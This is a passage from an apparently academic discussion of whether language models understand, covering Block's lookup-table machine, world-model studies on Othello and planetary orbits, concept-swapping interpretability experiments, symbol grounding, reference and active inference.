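People who deny that machines understand often say that machines only detect patterns. Pattern detection means picking up regularities in data, which can range from counting how often "pie" follows "apple" to working out from tables of observations that planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did. Whether this objection counts against a machine depends on which regularities it has picked up and how it stores them. At one extreme is a table of ready-made answers. A table of word frequencies does a little more. A network may also form a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that the network can use to make predictions.

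### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the table of answers in 1981. He imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. If the conversation has a limited length, the judge can type only finitely many different messages at each turn. Block supposes that programmers have written a sensible reply for each point in every possible conversation. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored beside it. The machine would talk as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own.

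Searle concluded from the Chinese Room that no program is enough for understanding. Block draws the more modest conclusion that some inner workings don't produce intelligence, however good the behaviour, and he leaves open which ones do.

Block's machine is a problem for anyone who identifies understanding with a set of abilities. If the judge asks why a house burned down, what would have saved it, and how to put the explanation in other words, the table contains a good reply to each question. It has none of the gaps that made Chen's LOOK-UP fail. A defender of Hills can reply that cognitive control means *using* the relation between a reason and a conclusion, which this machine never does. Its entries about wiring and about smoking are separate strings, and only the programmer who wrote them saw the connection. This reply seems right, but it makes understanding depend on what happens inside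 the system as well as on what it can do.

### Why a language model is not such a table

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible sequences of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰.

There are far more possible sequences of 100 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, which contains something like 10⁸⁰. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish. But even if only two tokens could sensibly come next at each step, which is far too few, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰ sensible sequences, or about 10³⁰. A very large network has perhaps 10¹² parameters. No trained model can store a reply to each sequence, so it must do something other than look up the answer when it gets new text.

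Pattern detection might only be counting words. An *n-gram model* takes the last few words and looks up what followed them in its training text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example "The best pet is a". If those words occur 200 times in the text and "dog" comes next 90 times, the model gives "dog" a probability of 90/200, or 0.45. This works for common phrases, but most longer sequences never appear in the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ six-word sequences, so even a text of ten trillion words contains fewer than one in a thousand trillion of them.

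Some sceptics think that language models are enormous n-gram models, perhaps with some crude rules of thumb added. Beckmann and Queloz call this the deflationary view and accept that it is partly true, because there is evidence that models memorise fragments of text and learn n-gram statistics. They think the view is hard to reconcile with "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to get new examples right as well. The network typically becomes simpler inside when this happens, whereas a lookup table only grows as cases are added. The training task stays the same throughout, so one can't infer from it whether a network has stored examples or found a rule.

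### The Othello board

Researchers often study what a network has learned by using small artificial worlds whose workings they know completely. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. The researchers trained a network to predict a legal next move from lists of moves, such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise. According to Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network had no strategy to copy either.

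The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, which the list of moves doesn't give directly because a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the main network's internal activity, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers altered that activity to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board.

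A frequency table contains nothing like this. Two games can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and the table would have unrelated entries for them, whereas a network that tracks the board would be in much the same state after both. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report up to 99% accuracy in an unsupervised test of whether the models' internal features match the board, and consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work.

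In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead tested how a trained network learns a new task, and got a less favourable result. They assigned each board position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network a little further on a few examples, and checked its answers on other games. If the network generalises from the board position, two games that end in the same position should get the same answer. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored 0.703 for this agreement. An identical network never trained on Othello scored 0.708. Othello training raised the score a good deal for three of the four other network types and somewhat for the fourth, but all four became worse at telling different positions apart.

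Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but even then the reconstructed board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have learned little more about the board than legal moves require.

These results are compatible. The probes show that the network contains information about the board, and the alterations show that this information affects its choice of moves. But the network doesn't readily apply the information to other questions, such as whether black or white has more discs. We would say that a person with the same limits understood which moves were legal but had only a slight understanding of the position.

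### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues based their test on an example from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would be but could not explain why they moved in ellipses. Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force, which he could apply to many other things. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation.

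They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. To find out what law they implied, the researchers took five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit the predictions in each. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

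This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of why things happen, but weaker evidence that networks of this kind can't get from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's explanation of them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa's group had presented the data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training, it represented space too imprecisely to have reliable distances, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

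Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δ*t* is a short interval, then approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³ × Δ*t*²,

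where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms carry on the planet's existing motion, and the third adds the pull of the sun. When the network could use only two positions, probes recovered the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use a hundred, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse about equally well (0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9).

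The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better over long stretches, because noise disturbed it less. Anyone who judged the two networks by their predictions would therefore choose the one without Newton's law. This supports the claim by Liu's group that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They suggest that only the Newtonian network would cope with radically new situations, but they call this speculation. Unlike Newton, they also knew the physics in advance. They chose a context of two positions because of that knowledge, and their probes could find a force only because they knew to look for one.

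Like the ellipse-fitting network, Kepler didn't have Newton's law, but he surely understood something about how planets move. A system may understand the shape of orbits without understanding their cause, so it would be harsh to conclude that the network understands nothing.

### Changing a step in the middle

Othello networks and orbit predictors model tiny domains compared with a chatbot's. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. At each layer, a network's activity corresponds to a point in a many-dimensional space like the one Wright describes. For every word that is a single token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in this space that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now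 or later.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The activity in the model's middle layers pointed strongly in the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such exchanges produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on the smallest model and 70% on two larger ones. Because the "spider" direction might simply contain some "8", the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to get the number. The same exchange can also affect several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's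 answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a wider test of this kind, though, only 76 of 192 exchanges worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchanges.

These experiments address the doubt that a probe may find information the network never uses. They also bear on Grimm's idea that someone who grasps a map of dependence can change one item and follow the effect to another. Inside the model, the number of legs does depend on the animal. But the researchers made the change, so the experiments don't establish that the model can consider such changes for itself.

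Another experiment used a Spanish passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Apparently the model uses one process to write in a language and another to answer questions about that language. We would expect a person who could continue the passage in Spanish to also say that it was in Spanish.

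Gurnee and colleagues compare the components that work in this way to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the brain makes some information available for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They acknowledge that their method produces a list of active concepts without showing how these fit together. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model has connected them into the fact that spiders have eight legs. If understanding is a grasp of how things relate, this is a serious gap in the evidence.

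### The functionalist case for machine understanding

Functionalists can use findings like these to argue for machine understanding without relying only on good conversation:

1. To understand a subject is to have internal states that do a certain job. They stand for the parts of the subject, depend on one another as those parts do, and guide one's answers when the case changes.
2. Some trained networks have states that do this job for some subjects.
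3. So those networks understand those subjects.

Block's machine is not a counterexample, because its entries don't depend on one another in this way. A functionalist can also count connections with things outside the system as part of the functional role, in which case a network trained only on text may not qualify.

Beckmann and Queloz develop the second premise in detail by distinguishing three grades of understanding in language models. A model has *conceptual* understanding when it connects the many descriptions and appearances of one thing. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects such concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has *principled* understanding when it has found a rule that unifies many facts, as seems to happen in grokking.

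Their main example of a concept comes from an earlier Claude model, in which Anthropic researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it was most active only when the bridge was present. When the researchers set the component to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the component affects the model's output, but it shows less about what the component does at normal strength. Exchanging a spider for an ant is better evidence of that.

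Concepts also require a difference between correct and incorrect use. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the proposal that training provides this difference by selecting internal states for what they do, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. On this proposal, a state selected for tracking the bridge is in error when it responds to a different bridge. An engagement theorist may answer that training selects for correct predictions about words, and that the bridge matters only to the extent that it affects those words.

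The grades allow for a model that understands one thing well and another badly, but they don't settle every case. An ellipse is a compact rule that unifies many observed positions, so Kepler's network arguably reaches the highest grade as readily as Newton's. To distinguish the two, the grades would also have to require that the rule identify what *causes* the positions.

### Arguments from what machines lack

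In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions as well as understanding. They say their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism. Their method is also different. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France, and then argue that these capacities form a network, so a system with some of them must have the others.

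Much of the book attacks the sceptics, including their argument that a language model is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A sceptic could add that word prediction explains everything the model does. But if "everything" includes understanding questions, she has conceded that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she wanted to prove. This works against the slogan, but a more careful sceptic would say that she has looked for the further mechanisms that understanding needs and not found them. The orbit study is an example of such a search.

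They also deny that poor performance shows the absence of a mind, because children make things up and walk off mid-conversation, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

Cappelen and Dever call arguments that list what machines are missing "games of lack". They consider eight, including arguments from the lack of a body, of grounding, of original intentionality and of anything that could be good or bad for the machine. The arguments from engagement have the same form. One can dispute the premise that understanding requires the feature or the premise that the machine lacks it. One can also start from the machine's apparent understanding. If it is clear that ChatGPT understands the question about France, then either it has the supposedly missing feature or understanding doesn't require it.

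Whether it is reasonable to reverse the argument depends on which claim is more secure. It is quite plausible that ChatGPT understands a question about a capital city, so a theory of understanding that denies this needs very strong support. It is much less obvious that ChatGPT understands grief, and there the requirement may well be more secure than the observation. Block's machine is a problem for this method because it would answer the question about France just as well. Anyone who relies on observation alone must therefore credit it with understanding too, or explain why we should withdraw the observation once we learn how the machine works. The natural explanation appeals to the machine's internal workings. But Cappelen and Dever deny that studying a model's mechanisms can help us discover its mental states, whereas Beckmann and Queloz treat such study as the main evidence.

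### Having a model without understanding it

A sceptic can accept all the evidence that networks contain world models and reply that only the networks' users understand those models. The sceptic can compare a network to an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system whose gears move small planets at the right relative speeds. An astronomer can use an orrery to predict where the real planets will be, but nobody thinks the orrery understands astronomy.

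Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar argument about knowledge and belief. He allows that a language model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, but points out that an encyclopedia does too, without literally knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He also anticipates the reply that training may have produced more sophisticated mechanisms, and answers that, whatever they are, the model on its own has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. A person unsure about Burundi can look at a map or ask somebody, while the bare model can only produce likely words.

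The comparison with an encyclopedia now looks too weak. A reader has to combine an encyclopedia's entries, whereas Claude itself combined a fact about webs with a fact about legs. The orrery operates its own model, but it can use it for only one thing. A system that used one model to predict, explain, diagnose and answer questions about what might have happened would be much less like an orrery. The transformer that Vafa's group trained on Othello could not do this even for that game.

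These replies don't answer Shanahan's point about checking, because it concerns the system's relation to the world rather than how well the system uses the information it has. He applies the point to the bare model and to simple question-answering programs, and grants that a larger system could meet such external standards. A functionalist may ask why checking is part of understanding rather than a way of keeping it accurate. After all, the well-read woman can't check anything about Lisbon from her chair. But she knows what it would be to find out she was wrong, and it is doubtful that a bare sequence predictor has anything comparable.

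### Passive learning and shallow learning

Complaints about machines often pair "passive" with "pattern detection", but the terms describe different things. A learner is passive if it receives data without influencing what comes next. Pattern detection concerns what the learner finds in the data, which may be a word count or a law of nature.

The Othello network learned passively from records of random games and never played one, yet it formed a crude internal representation of the board. By contrast, a program can learn noughts and crosses by playing thousands of games against itself and keeping a score for each position. This program learns from the results of its own actions, but it ends up with only a lookup table of fewer than 6,000 positions.

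In the orbit experiments, Liu's networks did better than the first network because they were given a better representation of space and a shorter stretch of the past. They were equally passive, so passivity doesn't explain why the first network missed Newton's law. Newton couldn't intervene on the planets either, though he could experiment on other bodies. Simulated orbits are an unusually easy case, since one simple law produces all the data and there are no hidden causes to mislead the learner. Acting may matter more where hidden causes exist.

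A passively trained machine may therefore learn more than shallow statistics, but even one with a world model could lack something that understanding requires. Anyone who thinks passive machines can't understand has to say what that is. One answer is a connection between the model and the things it is supposed to represent.

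## The connection between words and things

A Chinese–English dictionary would help the man in Searle's room only because he already understands English. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) instead imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese. You would look up one string of characters, find another, look that up too, and never reach anything you understood. Harnad thinks you might succeed if you already spoke another language, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts, but that nobody could learn a first language this way.

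A program that has only symbols is in the position of the first-language learner. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how its symbols could have meanings of their own, and not only the meanings people read into them. *Grounding* is whatever connects the symbols to the things they are about.

### A way out of the dictionary

Harnad's solution is to tie some words to the senses. When a system sees a horse, it forms an *iconic* representation, an internal copy of the shape that the horse casts on its sensors. It can tell two horses apart by comparing their copies, but it can't yet recognise a horse as a horse, because the copies vary endlessly and blend into those of mules and donkeys. It has to learn from examples and feedback which features reliably separate horses from things it might confuse with them. It then attaches the name "horse" to the resulting *categorical* representation.

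Only a base of elementary words needs direct contact with things, because a system can learn many other words from descriptions. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise the first zebra it met. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, which is roughly how image classifiers now work.

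Harnad doesn't equate sensing with meaning. He says an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a system that produces "horse" in front of horses has stated nothing until it can combine the word with others. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises a further difficulty. Tying a word to a stored image only ties one representation to another, and we still need to know what makes the image about horses. Harnad's answer is that horses affected the sensors and a history of dealing with them shaped the categories. But if that causal history is what makes the image about horses, there may be ways to get it other than through eyes.

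### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, A accepts the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what she means.

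The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A language model learns only from form, the observable marks or sounds.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

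The first premise is partly a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that someone can use it to evoke. Understanding means finding *i* given *e*. The second premise is true of what they call language models, systems trained only to predict strings. It isn't true of a model also trained on captioned photos, and they accept that such a model could conceivably learn some meaning. They also accept that a large collection of Java code contains a little grounding, because programmers include tests that state what a program should output, but they think a learner would need its developers' help to recognise these tests.

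Bender and Koller support the third premise by imagining a model that has read English text and, separately, seen a pile of unlabelled photos. Someone shows it a new photo and asks how many dogs are jumping. They agree that the test is absurdly unfair and say this is their point, since the training data lack what the model would need. It is a good point about dogs in photos but less secure as a general principle, because a learner can sometimes infer what its data leave out, as the Othello network inferred a board it was never shown.

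Bender and Koller also made predictions that have held up poorly. They put GPT-2, then a well-known language model, in the octopus's place. Its advice about the bear included "Take one stick and punch the bear" and then running to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five on different attempts, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could do the sum. In the same year, Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers without error after seeing a few worked examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that newer models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults too, so in their version of the story A and B might never notice the octopus.

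The mistake seems to have come from treating memorisation as the only alternative to meaning. Bender and Koller argued that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. But no trained network stores a reply to every message, and the structure it uses instead may or may not deserve to be called meaning.

The claim about coconuts still holds. If the octopus were shown a coconut, a mango and a nail, it couldn't tell which one "coconut" refers to. It may know that coconuts are brown and hairy, but it can't tell which of the objects is brown. More fluent messages would not help. Whether this gap amounts to a lack of understanding is much more controversial. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language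 in a non-trivial sense.

### Meaning as a place among concepts

One reply is that most of meaning doesn't lie in the connection between words and things that the octopus lacks. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that we understand many words that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine", and that even ordinary things don't fix the meaning of their names. We would recognise postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps sold entirely online, or pheromones used as stamps by intelligent ants, even though we had never considered them. They suggest we can do this because the concept of a stamp consists mostly of its links to other concepts. One pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this *conceptual role* view, reference is one optional part of a concept's role.

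They argue that a language model could learn such links from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as scientists could work out gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Their most striking example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often leaves a space for one in exactly the right place, with the nearby parts of the protein arranged around it.

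Experiments on language models support part of this. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Abdou and others, who found that the relations among colour words in text-only models resemble the relations people perceive among colours. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a small grid world written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. So it apparently already had the pattern of relations and needed only a few examples to connect it to the grid. The grid was made of text, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could connect these words to directions in physical space.

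The main objection to a purely relational account is that one pattern can fit more than one set of things. If colours were spaced evenly around a wheel and we knew only how close each was to the others, we could turn the wheel by a third, so that "red" landed on green, and every distance would stay the same. Human colour space is uneven enough to rule out many such turns. Still, a good fit between two patterns doesn't by itself make one *about* the other, just as a street plan that happened to match a city on another planet wouldn't be a map of that city.

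Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they don't claim that reference never matters. If they are right, the octopus partly understands "coconut". It knows that people can crack coconuts, eat them and fire them from a catapult, but not what they look like. It may be missing much less of the meaning of "treaty" or "prime number".

### Reference at second hand

Another reply is that the octopus's words refer to coconuts even though it can't recognise one. Hilary Putnam observed that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. She relies on experts to know the difference. Saul Kripke gave a related account of names. Somebody first names a thing and others pass the name on, so a chain of uses connects today's speakers with the thing. One defence of Searle's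 robot relied on these externalist theories.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies ideas about reference to machines. In its example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke has never met Peano, his one substantial belief about him is wrong, and that belief fits Gödel better. The name in his message refers to Peano only because its history leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

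Mandelkern and Linzen think this undermines the step from "the model gets only form" to "its words don't refer". A model trained on the sentence that Luke read has received form with a history, and that history counts toward reference whether or not the model has information about it. Putnam makes the same point with his best-known example, Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there who know no chemistry use "water" exactly as we do, but they refer to a different liquid. If speakers' knowledge doesn't settle what "water" refers to, a model's lack of information needn't settle whether its words refer.

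Reference then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. Perhaps a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a word as others do. Young children seem to have this intention even though they can't say anything sensible about reference, ants plainly don't, and language models are a hard case. To show that isolation doesn't prevent reference, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and transmits his replies. If Izzy learns to chat more or less normally, most of us would say that he can talk about Peano.

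This argument is persuasive, but it establishes less than it seems to. If reference is so easy, it is hardly a sign of understanding. The woman who confuses elms with beeches refers to elms while understanding next to nothing about them, and the words in Shanahan's encyclopedia refer to things although the book understands nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen are careful to ask only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself does. They answer people who call a model's output meaningless noise, but those who say that the model doesn't know what its words mean can accept their whole argument.

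### States with a job to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for grounding inside the model as well as in its words. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding": connecting a representation to something in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to the common ground between two people in a conversation, and to a database. They think only the first, *referential grounding*, solves the problem, since the others connect representations to more representations or presuppose the connection to the world.

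Their own proposal draws on theories of the kind that Beckmann and Queloz discuss. In these theories, selection by evolution or training gives an internal state its function, which helps determine what the state is about. For example, a frog's brain has a state that responds to passing flies and makes the tongue shoot out. On a common version of these theories, the state is about flies because it carries information about them, and today's frogs have it because carrying that information helped earlier frogs eat.

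Because training on text selects only for predicting words, Coelho Mollo and Millière put most weight on training with human feedback. When people prefer the answer that gets a fact right, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce it, and those states acquire the function of tracking that fact. On this account, a model can be grounded without a camera or a body, and training on images doesn't guarantee grounding.

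How well this works depends on what the feedback rewards. People who compare answers often can't check them, so the training may favour whatever sounds right to the person judging, in which case the states' function is to track that person's opinions. The case is stronger for computer code, because if the reward depends on whether a program runs, the program's actual behaviour determines which states the training keeps.

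Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks in response what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding is at least a possible ingredient of understanding. A system whose states are about nothing can't be right or wrong about coconuts, so it presumably doesn't understand them. But the frog's state is about flies, and we don't credit frogs with much understanding of them.

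### Thinking without senses

Harnad assumes that meaning has to start with the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that it doesn't, because there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think but can't sense anything. He discusses the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's character Zoe, who has no sensory experience but still experiences thinking, for instance about mathematics. If Zoe is possible, we can't conclude that a language model has no thoughts merely because it has no senses.

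Chalmers, like Piantadosi and Hill, explains the content of such thoughts by the inferences that connect them, but he holds that these thoughts can be true or false in the full sense. He acknowledges that strong externalists may deny that pure thinkers can think at all. Mathematics is also the most favourable case. It is easy to believe that Zoe could grasp what a prime number is, but much harder to see how she would come to think about coconuts or wonder whether they exist. The possibility of pure thinkers doesn't show that any existing model is one.

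Nobody is in Zoe's position, but some people lack one sense, and the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group has studied what they know about things that can be perceived only through that sense. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed, except about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seem instead to have inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal, for example that a bat has fur because it is a mammal.

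A second study from the group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), bears more directly on understanding. The blind participants were less likely than the sighted to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour more often than two cars. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. In Hills's terms, the blind participants could work with the relation between a thing's colour and the reasons for it. In some ways they were better at the explanations than at the facts, whereas the philosopher John Locke had supposed that a blind person could learn only isolated facts about colour.

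This is good evidence that people can understand a lot about colour without having seen it. It doesn't follow that a system with no senses could do the same, because blind people touch bananas, stop at junctions, and talk about colour with people who see it, so they have plenty of grounded concepts to build on. They presumably still lack what Mary gained when she saw the rose. A language model may have the opposite profile. "Bananas are yellow" is the sort of fact it can pick up from text, so getting the fact right is little evidence that it has the explanation.

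### What images add

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared language models' ratings of 4,442 words with existing ratings from people, 829 in one collection and 3,500 in another. Some ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is or how early in life people learn it. Others covered how much people experience the thing through each sense, or act on it with the hands, the mouth or other parts of the body. The models' ratings were most like people's on features that involve neither senses nor movement, less so on sensory features, and least so on features of bodily action.

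Models that had learned from images as well as text came closer to people on the visual features. The images probably contributed, since the gain appeared where one would expect it, but models from different companies and generations also differ in many other ways. Ratings are also a narrow test, because a model could give odd answers about how much people use their feet on a ladder and still explain well how ladders work. The study does show that models trained on text alone differ from people on particular kinds of features, and that adding images closes only part of the gap.

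Adding pictures helps only unevenly. A common way to train a vision-language model is to have it match images with captions, so that a photo of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar numerical representations. This partly solves the octopus's problem with the coconut. Yet van Duijn and colleagues report that such models have struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and that a 2026 study finds many of the known weaknesses still present. One plausible reason is that a model can usually match a caption mentioning a cup and a table to its photo without working out which is on top, so the training does little to teach it how objects are arranged.

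Better training may well correct this, and cameras could then connect a model's words with a very wide range of things, but that connection would not amount to engagement. Suppose a shop links its security camera to a model that names every object and customer correctly. Real oranges cause the model to output "orange", and any mistake it made with the word would be a mistake about oranges. But it has never picked one up, nothing it does affects what it sees next, and it loses nothing if a thief empties the shelf. Izzy is in nearly the opposite position. He has never sensed an orange, but he asks people for things, gets answers, and badly wants to leave his chamber. Grounding and engagement are therefore different conditions, and a defender of engagement who relies on the symbol grounding problem has to explain why the model in the shop, whose words are already connected to oranges, would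 understand those words better if it could also handle oranges.

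## Learning by acting and learning by watching

One possible reason is that handling oranges would teach the model things it can't learn from its camera. Pushing an orange would show that oranges roll, and pulling one from the bottom of a pile would show what holds the pile up. Customers sometimes do these things in front of the camera, but the model can't control when they do or repeat the action with a different orange. On this view, understanding something requires interaction, which means acting on it and observing the results.

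Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, put forward a prominent recent version of this argument. The group includes the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Living organisms learn models of the world in order to control what happens to them, so their models have to capture how their own actions change what they sense.
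2. By acting on these models, organisms constantly test them.
3. Genuine understanding develops only from models that a learner has anchored to the world in this way.
4. Generative AI learns passively, from data that it did nothing to bring about.
5. So generative AI doesn't develop genuine understanding.

### Two ways to be less surprised

The argument draws on *active inference*, a theory that treats perception and action as two ways of doing the same job. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) starts from the observation that an organism stays alive only within a limited range of states. A fish can't live out of water, so being out of water is a "surprising" state for a fish. If an organism's model gives a sensation *y* the probability *P*(*y*), the surprise, in the technical sense used here, is −ln *P*(*y*), which is large when the sensation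 is improbable.

Calculating this quantity directly is usually too hard, because many different causes could have produced the same sensation. According to the theory, organisms instead reduce a related quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = *D*[*Q*(*x*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *y*)] − ln *P*(*y*)

Here *x* stands for the hidden causes of the sensation, and *Q*(*x*) is what the organism currently believes about them. The first term measures how far these beliefs are from the ones its model would justify given *y*, and the second is the surprise. Suppose you expect to be warm in bed and wake up cold. You can reduce the first term by changing your beliefs, such as by concluding that the window is open. You can reduce the second by closing the window, which makes your sensations more like the ones you expected. In this theory, perception is changing your beliefs and action is changing your sensations.

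Organisms also plan, and in the theory, a plan's score depends on whether it leads to preferred results and how much uncertainty it removes. Someone who has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen will open a few cupboards first to learn where things are, even though this doesn't itself produce a meal.

Language models look mathematically similar to organisms because the penalty in their training, −log *p*, is also a measure of surprise. But a network that learns from a fixed body of text can reduce this surprise only by changing its parameters. It can't act to make the next word match its prediction, or look for a sentence that would reduce its uncertainty.

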